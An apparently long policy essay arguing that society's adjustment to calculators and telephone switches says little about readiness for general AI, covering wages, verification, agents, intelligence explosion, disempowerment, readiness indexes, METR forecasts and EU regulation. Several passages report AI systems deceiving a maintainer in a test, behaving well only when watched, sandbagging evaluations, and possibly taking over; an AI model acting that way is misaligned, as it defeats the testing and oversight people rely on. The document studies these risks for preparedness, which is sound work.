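People also prepared for these machines. AT&T's local companies typically spent two or three years getting ready to convert an exchange, and telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the operators who were about to be displaced. By 1983, about a decade after pocket calculators went on sale, researchers had carried out dozens of studies of how the calculators affected children's learning. Most of this preparation was local, and much of it came after the machine had appeared. That was good enough because a school or chess federation could change a bad rule the following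 year.

A more accurate premise 2 would be that society adapted to narrow machines over several decades, with a fair amount of preparation, and that the change left some of the workers they replaced worse off. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise. Even if general systems were exactly like calculators and telephone switches, this history would be a reason to prepare for them.

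## What changes when one system is better at almost everything

Premise 3 of the calculator argument is that general systems resemble calculators in the respects that matter. Both do mental work much faster than a brain and are easy to copy. But people coped with narrow machines because they could move to other work, notice most mistakes and keep the important decisions, and usually had decades to adjust. A system that is better at almost everything could weaken each of these protections.

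### Other work

A telephone operator who lost her job to a mechanical switch could become a typist, because the switch couldn't type. A general system might be able to do both jobs. Economists who expect people to keep working anyway usually appeal to comparative advantage. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you give up less by doing it than someone else would, and you can have one even if the other person is better at everything.

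Noah Smith's blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example. One unit of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient.

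This works only while computing power is scarce. If a second unit cost less than $800, the patient would do better to pay for the AI than to see the human doctor for free.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a machine reviews files for half a cent each. A person who reviews two an hour can earn at most a cent an hour doing the same work, because clients will use the machine rather than pay more. For that person to earn $15 an hour, the machine's price would have to rise 1,500-fold.

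People would look for work that is harder to automate, but a similar limit applies there. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which machines can do every job, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. In the long run, a worker's wage is at most

*A* × *C*

where *C* is the computing power needed to replace the worker at whichever of their tasks takes the most, and *A* is the output gained from one more unit of computing power. If *Q* is all the computing power in the economy, labour's share of national income is at most

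Σ*C* / (*Q* + Σ*C*)

with Σ*C* added up over all workers. This share falls towards zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. On those figures, eight billion people would receive less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of all income.

People and machines can't simply divide up the essential work, because the machines' part would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size. To keep the whole economy growing, owners of computing power would have to use some of it to do the human part too. Even so, Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, though workers would receive a tiny share of an enormous economy.

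Matthew Barnett is less optimistic in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, because some resources can't grow. Barnett uses a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *A* · *L<sup>a</sup>* · *K<sup>b</sup>* · *W<sup>c</sup>*

where *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is labour (people and AI together), *K* is capital such as factories, *W* is land, and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. The wage is the output added by one more worker, *aY*/*L*. To see what fixed land does, take *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and suppose that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. The wage falls by half unless technology doubles output to make up for it. Barnett thinks technology may well keep up for many years but must eventually run into physical limits, and guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045. That number is only a guess, but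 the formula does show how wages could fall even while the economy grew.

Smith replies that a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for computing power, so its price will rise and human pay can rise too. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, each extra unit of computing power eventually adds the same amount of output, so the price levels off. Smith also concedes that people could end up like horses. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their stables took up urban land that had become more valuable for other purposes. AI could similarly outbid people for energy and land, so Smith favours some legal limit on data centres.

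Another reply is that customers will want a human. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that as machines make goods cheaper, people will spend more in the "relational sector", such as teaching, nursing and hospitality, where human involvement is part of what they are paying for. When people bid for art prints in one experiment, they valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. Richer American households already spend disproportionately on things like restaurant meals and education.

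This reply is more durable than Smith's because it doesn't depend on computing power staying scarce. But art prints are weak evidence about jobs for billions of people, and somebody must have the money to pay those workers. Restrepo asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child a much better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and is less confident about developing countries, whose economies depend on selling goods to rich countries.

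Physical work may also take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that a robot needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second to handle objects or find its way around, and that all the world's AI chips could perform about 10<sup>22</sup>. That is enough to run between ten thousand and ten million robots at once. If such work is essential and remains expensive to automate, people can keep a substantial share of income. How long that would last is unclear. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and better algorithms have been increasing effective computing power about tenfold a year. If robots benefited equally, there could be enough computing power in three years to run ten billion of them instead of ten million, though manufacturers would still have to build them.

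### Checking the answers

Whether work is automated may depend more on how well people can measure the result than on how much skill the work takes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pay for easily measured work will fall towards the cost of computing, however skilled the work is. Mathematics, for example, takes as much skill as almost any work, but a computer can check a finished proof.

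Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. It is written in Lean, a language that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to trust Claude or understand how it found the argument. Although a general system produced the proof, people can be about as sure of it as they are of a calculator's answer.

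Most advice is hard to check. Suppose a city asks a general system whether to close one of its two hospitals. No specification defines the right answer. The effects may take years to appear, and because the city can try only one option, it will never see what would have happened otherwise. If the system understands hospitals better than the city's experts do, they may disagree with it only because they have missed something.

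*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) predicts that supervision will become harder as the gap between a system and its human overseers widens. One danger it describes is that a system could confidently give answers it knows are wrong, and people would fail to find the errors when they check.

AI systems currently tend to be weaker at tasks that are hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that the agents could not yet do such research. But the reviewers could recognise bad papers because they understood the field better than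 the agents did, and they would lose that advantage if the agents overtook them.

People already follow advice they can't check. Most patients couldn't verify a diagnosis, so they rely on their doctor's qualifications and record, and sometimes ask for a second opinion. People could treat advice from AI the same way, and Shah and colleagues want to use AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems. But an independent opinion is hard to get. Two copies of KataGo can misjudge the same ring of stones, and two copies of a language model may well produce the same bad plan for the hospitals.

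### Goals over many steps

An AI agent works towards a goal by taking an action, observing the result and choosing another action, possibly thousands of times. A calculator, by contrast, has no goal, and KataGo can only choose its next move. If a company told an agent to cut its shipping costs without specifying how, the agent might read contracts, write to suppliers and change orders for weeks.

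Those steps can include things the company would never have approved. KataGo's developer could write down exactly what counts as a win, but nobody can do that for serving a company well without harming anyone else. Developers therefore rely partly on examples and ratings, and the system may learn something slightly different from what they intended.

This creates a kind of failure that calculators don't have. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes, where a system doesn't realise it will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. An agent that burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. Ordinary testing can make such mistakes much rarer, but a misaligned agent might look for ways around the tests. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent attacked a real software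 project and tried to deceive its maintainer, although the institute says no harm resulted.

People can still limit what an agent can do. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, and Shah and colleagues propose treating AI systems like untrusted employees, with restricted access and constant monitoring. This would probably stop many failures. But the shipping agent is useful because it can sign contracts and change orders. A company that withholds those permissions gives up much of the benefit and may lose business to one that grants them.

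### Copies that share what they learn

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over brains:

- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- larger working memory and better memorisation
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- perfect copying, including of memories
- direct sharing of what each copy has learned.

Calculators have a few of these advantages. They process numbers extremely fast, and one unit works exactly like the next. But a calculator learns nothing, so its copies have no experience to share, and someone usually has to enter each calculation.

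Copying matters much more when a machine can do a whole job. A hospital that needs another heart specialist has to find one who has already trained for years. If an AI could do the specialist's work, the hospital could start another copy that remembered every earlier case, and what one copy learned could go into all the others. AT&T, by contrast, needed decades to install its switches.

Copies are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The estimate assumes recent trends continue for a decade, which they may not.

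Copying also spreads errors. Every faulty Pentium had the same flaw, but it affected only division. A flaw in a widely used general model could affect hospitals, banks and software companies at once, and an attack that works on one copy will often work on the rest.

More copies don't automatically mean better results. Each copy needs chips and electricity, and more advanced models may need much more of both. Genewein and colleagues also point out that human organisations benefit from people with different specialities. A thousand copies of the same model could read a thousand contracts at once, but they might all overlook the same clause. It is still unknown whether they can achieve anything similar to what a group of different specialists can.

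### Machines that improve machines

Machines that design better machines might set off Good's intelligence explosion, depending on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in the first year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the fifth takes 16 years and there is no explosion.

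No physical process can keep doubling forever. Genewein and colleagues expect any such growth to level off eventually, but nobody knows whether it would do so just above human ability or far beyond it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a more modest argument from existing trends. It estimates that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system needs a tenth as much computing power as the year before and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI and human research effort were equal one year and these trends continued, their total would be about 13 times as large the next year. The paper concludes that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

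More effort doesn't bring equally more progress, however. Drug trials take time however many researchers are waiting for the results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect faster progress in mathematics than in drug development. Genewein and colleagues describe seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop the process on the way to superintelligence:

| Bottleneck | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
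| Too little good training data | Simulations and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Profits from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks turn out not to be enough | A new approach, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | Better researchers, including AI ones |
| AI can't form new concepts, having learned from human ones | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of AI systems |
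| No fast, reliable way to measure general ability above human level | AI-assisted testing, though this is largely unsolved |
| Governments or the public deliberately slow development | Commercial and international competition |

The measurement problem seems especially serious. AlphaZero could improve by playing itself because the rules of chess determine who won. AI developers have clear measures for some of their work, such as how fast a program runs, and AI systems already help with that work. They have no such measure of whether a new model gives wiser advice. A process that improves whatever is easy to score could therefore produce systems that are extraordinary at mathematics but only a little better at running a hospital.

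Restrepo's model also contains no explosion. When AI does scientific research in the model, technology advances at a rate set by the growth of computing power. But Restrepo takes that growth as given, and Good's argument is partly about machines that would speed it up, so the model doesn't rule out an explosion.

Even a limited speed-up would cause problems, because people wouldn't speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

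### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill most of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what ordinary people want. This can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

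The losses could also reinforce one another. If most income went to the owners of computing power, as in Restrepo's model, governments would depend on those owners for tax, and the owners could use their money to influence elections and the media. Citizens who objected could no longer apply pressure by going on strike. Each decision to replace a person with AI might look reasonable at the time, because the AI really would be cheaper or better.

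However, people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but are well looked after, largely because they vote. Laws could similarly give everyone a share of the income from AI. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But these countries still need most other adults to work, and their governments have never had to choose between the interests of voters and those of a few companies that produce almost everything.

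Calculators and telephone switches did not raise this problem, because each replaced people in only a few roles. A government that no longer needed people to do calculations still needed them as soldiers, clerks and taxpayers.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think arguments like these give too much weight to what AI systems can do. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations stay in control. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

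Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from power, the ability to change the world around it. An AI system might design a better electricity grid than any engineer, but it can't build one unless people give it land, money and permission. People today are far more powerful than people were 10,000 years ago because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. If AI is another tool, it can make people more powerful too. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human work.

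They also separate three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and other organisations adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and adoption is usually slow where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals have good reason to be careful. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. A promising drug that an AI designs in an afternoon still has to go through clinical trials. In their newer essay with Bommasani, they take AI self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace.

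This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligent system would transform the world almost as soon as somebody built it. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because people can hand over power voluntarily. If a company lets AI manage its purchasing and its costs fall, its competitors will probably do the same. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself has described a future in which AI makes most of the decisions that Apple's Tim Cook makes now. The post also asks what people will do once machines replace brain power, which people turned to when machines replaced muscle.

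Slow adoption also helps less with some problems than with others. An otherwise sympathetic article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, raises the concern that AI lets people do things at greater volume and speed than ever before, and says Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on this. A criminal can use AI to send a million personalised scam messages even if hospitals are slow to adopt it.

Several of the differences hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. General systems give advice that no specification covers, and agents choose their own steps towards a goal. A single flaw can appear in every copy of a model, across every kind of work. Displaced workers may also find that the same kind of system is already competing for their next job, though slow adoption would give them more time to find one. An intelligence explosion and a broad loss of human influence are much more uncertain,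 and Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that either would happen quickly. But premise 3 is false even if neither happens, because the other differences still separate general systems from calculators.

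## What being ready would mean, and by when

How humanity coped with calculators is poor evidence of how it will cope with general systems, because the two differ in too many ways. Those differences don't show that humanity is unready. The claim "humanity is not ready" is incomplete until you say who must be ready, for what, to what standard and by when, and people who agree with the claim often differ on those four points.

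### Bostrom and Brundage

Bostrom made the best-known version of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he compares people facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. He writes that superintelligence is something for which people are "not ready now and will not be ready for a long time". Miles Brundage's job at OpenAI was to advise its executives and board on readiness for AGI. Ten years after Bostrom's book, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for it.

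| | Bostrom, 2014 | Brundage, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Humanity | OpenAI, the other leading laboratories and the world |
| For what | An intelligence explosion | Increasingly capable AI, including AGI |
| To what standard | Conduct mature enough for the power involved | To "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern" it |
| By when | Before the explosion, at an unknown date | "The relevant time", which he doesn't date |

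Bostrom wrote in 2014 that humanity was "not ready now" for superintelligence and would not be ready "for a long time". Being unready in 2014 would have been harmless if superintelligence were a century away. With "for a long time", he was forecasting how long preparation would take. Humanity is in trouble only if preparation takes longer than the machine takes to arrive, and Bostrom says we have little idea when it will arrive. So his statement is a reason to start early, but it doesn't by itself predict that superintelligence will arrive before people are ready. Twelve years later, nobody can say whether the "long time" is over, because the passage gives no standard for deciding.

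Brundage's version is more useful because it separates OpenAI's readiness to handle its own systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI. It also separates being ready from being on track to be ready in time. Brundage thought nobody was ready in 2024, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute that. He thought whether anyone was on track depended on safety culture, regulation and how difficult safety turned out to be. The vaguest part of his version is the word "beneficially". People could disagree about whether it describes a system that cured several diseases and put millions of people out of work.

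Humanity can't act as a single body, so who has to be ready depends on the danger. For some dangers, every developer has to be ready, because one careless company could release a system that nobody can control. A competent government can handle other dangers alone. For example, it can support its country's displaced workers even if neighbouring countries do nothing for theirs.

A government with generous unemployment insurance is partly ready for mass job losses, but the insurance does nothing about an "AI takeover", which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warns of. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge on Earth as humans are now, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

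A usable standard for readiness has to set an acceptable level of risk, because no institution can promise that nothing will go wrong. Engineers do this when they build a sea wall to withstand the worst storm expected in 100 years. There is no agreed equivalent for general systems.

### Three things that resemble readiness

Suppose a hospital is about to let a general system plan patients' treatment. The hospital has fast computers, clean records and staff who know how to use the system, so it has adoption readiness, the capacity to use AI profitably. It also has resilience, because the staff can go back to working without the system if it fails. The managers have read about how such systems go wrong, so they have awareness too.

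The hospital may still be unready, perhaps because nobody has decided which treatments need a doctor's approval, or because the doctors who approve them can't tell a good plan from a bad one. The managers' awareness helps only if it leads them to fix these problems.

Resilience is the closest of the three to readiness, and for many harms it may be the most important part, because people can recover from a harm they failed to foresee. Brundage points out that adopting useful applications of AI could also make society resilient to more powerful or more widely abused systems. But resilience only helps when recovery is possible. A takeover, as Christiano defines it, leaves people unable to take back control, so the only adequate preparation is to prevent it.

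### What the readiness indexes measure

Several organisations publish scores that seem to measure readiness. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, first published in 2024, rates 174 countries on four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It uses data on matters such as internet access, schooling, research spending and how well a country's laws suit digital businesses. Singapore scored highest, at about 0.80 out of 1, and the United States scored 0.77.

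The British consultancy Oxford Insights rates governments in its Government AI Readiness Index. The 2024 edition covered 188 countries and combined 40 indicators under three headings: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States came first. The 2025 edition added resilience as a heading but still focused mainly on how well a government can use AI for the public's benefit.

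Both indexes are reasonable measures of how ready a country is to adopt AI, and they could help a finance minister understand why local firms aren't using it. But neither measures whether a country could cope with machines that outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. A country could top both without any means of stopping a dangerous system or any plan for paying people whose skills have lost their value. A high score might even mean a country has less time to prepare, because its companies can replace people sooner.

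A better index would include those questions. The experience of pandemic planners suggests that this would help less than you might hope.

### A high score before a pandemic

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It used 140 questions to score 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Unlike the AI indexes, it addressed the relevant danger. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the average was 40.2.

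COVID-19 arrived within months, and by May 2022 more than a million Americans had died of it. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had almost no excess deaths in the first two years.

Two countries prove little, but *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and, after adjusting for factors such as age, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a better predictor, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. If that link is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40% of infections. But it is far from certain that the link is causal, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways.

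The index's defenders reasonably point out that raw death counts make well-prepared countries look worse than they are. Countries with good laboratories and honest statistics record more of their deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die. In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but I know of no good reason to prefer raw death counts.

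Even so, the United States did much worse than a first-place score would suggest. The index gave part of the explanation, since it ranked the country near the bottom on access to health care. Its questions mostly covered whether a country had plans, laboratories and laws, so it couldn't measure whether leaders would use them or people would follow advice. Anyone who scores readiness for general systems will face the same problem, so rehearsals and public trust deserve as much weight as written plans.

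### METR's trend

Brundage once argued that forecasting wasn't the best use of people's time, because many sensible policies don't depend on exactly when a capability arrives. He changed his mind because he came to think most policymakers won't act unless the matter seems urgent. The date also determines which preparations are feasible, since a ten-year plan won't be finished in time for something that arrives in three.

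The most widely used evidence about dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

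Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year, because a year contains 3.33 such periods and 2<sup>3.33</sup> is about 10. The table extends this trend from 27 hours and also shows the slower seven-month doubling that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. In the table, a week means 40 working hours and a year means 2,000.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
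|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 270 hours (7 weeks) | 89 hours (2 weeks) |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours (16 months) | 290 hours (7 weeks) |
| November 2029 | 28,000 hours (14 years) | 950 hours (6 months) |

By the third year the two columns differ by a factor of nearly 30, so a modest error in the doubling time matters a lot. The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives one model's range as 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

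Critics also object to the 50% success rate. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these models. A project made of five such tasks would succeed only about 3% of the time. The objection is much stronger for the hospital than for tasks where a computer can check the answer, since a model that fails half the time on those can try again.

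The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes are rarely heavily penalized. METR has since added some tasks that require judgement. In one, described in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models had to design a test of AI that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, but the best model came close, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short.

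Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

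OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the trend more support. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so their horizon at this level of success more than doubled in seven months. Models may be improving quickly at tasks they sometimes manage, and more slowly at doing any task reliably. Reliability is usually what matters for readiness, because few organisations will hand over a job to a machine that fails half the time.

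The trend could also speed up if AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that this has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Naam cites an analysis by two economists in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

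### Forecasts in late 2026

That assessment made several forecasters expect general systems much sooner. The AI Futures Project called it the biggest single influence on its new forecasts, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano gave his forecasts in November, in a series of public lectures and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports another of Christiano's forecasts in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel published his own forecast in November too, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and then hosted a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil argued that general systems would take longer to arrive.

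| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% in the next year |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research from people | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
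| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The forecasts differ in large part because they are about different events. Christiano's two figures are compatible, for example, because a system able to overthrow a government might never try. The forecasts also share evidence, so several alarming ones provide weaker support than the same number of independent forecasts would. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world and reports that other experts dispute many of their premises.

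A broader group was calmer when surveyed a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of several hundred experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry. In results published in November 2025, the experts gave, on average, about a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, so their forecasts may well have changed.

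The disagreement matters less for planning than it might seem, because even Erdil, who expects the longest wait in the table, gives a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. By his estimate, preparations that finish in 2030 have at least that chance of being too late. Zvi adds that a plan should also work if the critical events don't come in 2027. That is a good reason to prefer preparations that would still be useful in 2040.

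### Conditions an outsider could check

The conditions below would be good evidence that humanity is ready for a general system that can do most office work. They need to be in place before such a system is widely used, which could happen as early as 2027 if the AI Futures Project is right. Brundage's own standard is broader, but an outsider could check each of these conditions.

For institutions:

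- Independent auditors can see all the evidence about a model's abilities and safety, and the developer can't remove their conclusions from the published report.
- Developers can show that a model behaves the same way whether or not it expects anyone to be checking.
- A named authority can halt the training or use of a dangerous model, and has rehearsed doing so.
- Hospitals, banks and power companies have practised running essential services without the model for a stated period.
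- Governments have a funded way to support people whose work disappears, even if it disappears in many occupations at once.

For public understanding:

- Most adults know that a general system can be excellent at one task and unreliable at a similar one.
- People who use AI for important decisions catch most of the serious errors that researchers plant in its advice, or know when to ask someone who can.
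- Most people know which body would issue a warning about a dangerous system, and trust it enough to act on the warning.

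## Whether institutions are ready

A country needs at least five things to cope with a general system that outperforms people at nearly all office work. It must know what the system can do and be able to make its developer follow rules, respond to emergencies, support people whose wages fall, and reach agreements with other governments.

| Function | What the system would demand | What is mainly missing in December 2026 |
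|---|---|---|
| Knowing what systems can do | Tests that work even if the model recognises them | Scientific methods |
| Binding rules | Duties that apply before release, and someone to enforce them | Political agreement |
| Emergency response | Stopping a model within hours, and repairing millions of computers within days | Procedures and staff |
| Income and work | Support for millions of people that doesn't rely on taxing wages | Laws and a new source of tax |
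| Agreement between states | Limits that each state can check the others are keeping | Trust and methods of checking |

Governments could fill many of these gaps within a few years if they chose to, but nobody yet knows how to produce reliable tests.

### Knowing what a system can do

Outside experts have begun to inspect AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. By June METR had concluded that regular checks of a whole company were feasible, and more promising than testing each model at release. Such checks can cover models that a company uses but hasn't released.

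Inspections can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

In its next report, released in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

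METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the methods but affirming that the risk is low. METR based that conclusion mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The first reason will disappear as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing non-public examples, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

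Governments have their own testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also gives officials without technical staff a shared summary of the evidence to start from. But it came out in February, four months before Anthropic released Fable 5, and an annual report is hard to keep current when models' time horizons grow roughly tenfold a year.

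More inspectors and faster reports would help with most of this, but they wouldn't stop models from sometimes recognising when they are being tested. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that models may do this more often than researchers believe. A model might then behave well only during the test, or "sandbag", which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers are making tests more realistic, but they also need to know whether models still recognise them as tests, and Anthropic admits that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

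If a model writes a working cyberattack, testers know that it can, but if it doesn't, they can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or is hiding it. Institutions could therefore soon be good at finding the minimum a model can do. Showing what a model can't do, or would never do, depends on solving open scientific problems.

### Rules with and without legal force

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would regulate AI systems according to their purpose. A program that ranked job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach suited narrow machines, but ChatGPT, released 19 months later, had no single purpose. Lawmakers had to add separate rules for general models before they could finish the law.

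| Date | Event | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | – |
| August 2024 | Law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for general models begin | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | New date for those duties | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months |

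EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for companies weren't finished. Most of those duties will now start 16 months late. METR has measured a rise in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and if that trend continues, the length will grow about twentyfold during the delay.

Despite the postponement, developers of general models have had duties since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess serious risks, try to reduce them and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe therefore has binding rules for the systems most relevant to this report, but it has had little time to enforce them.

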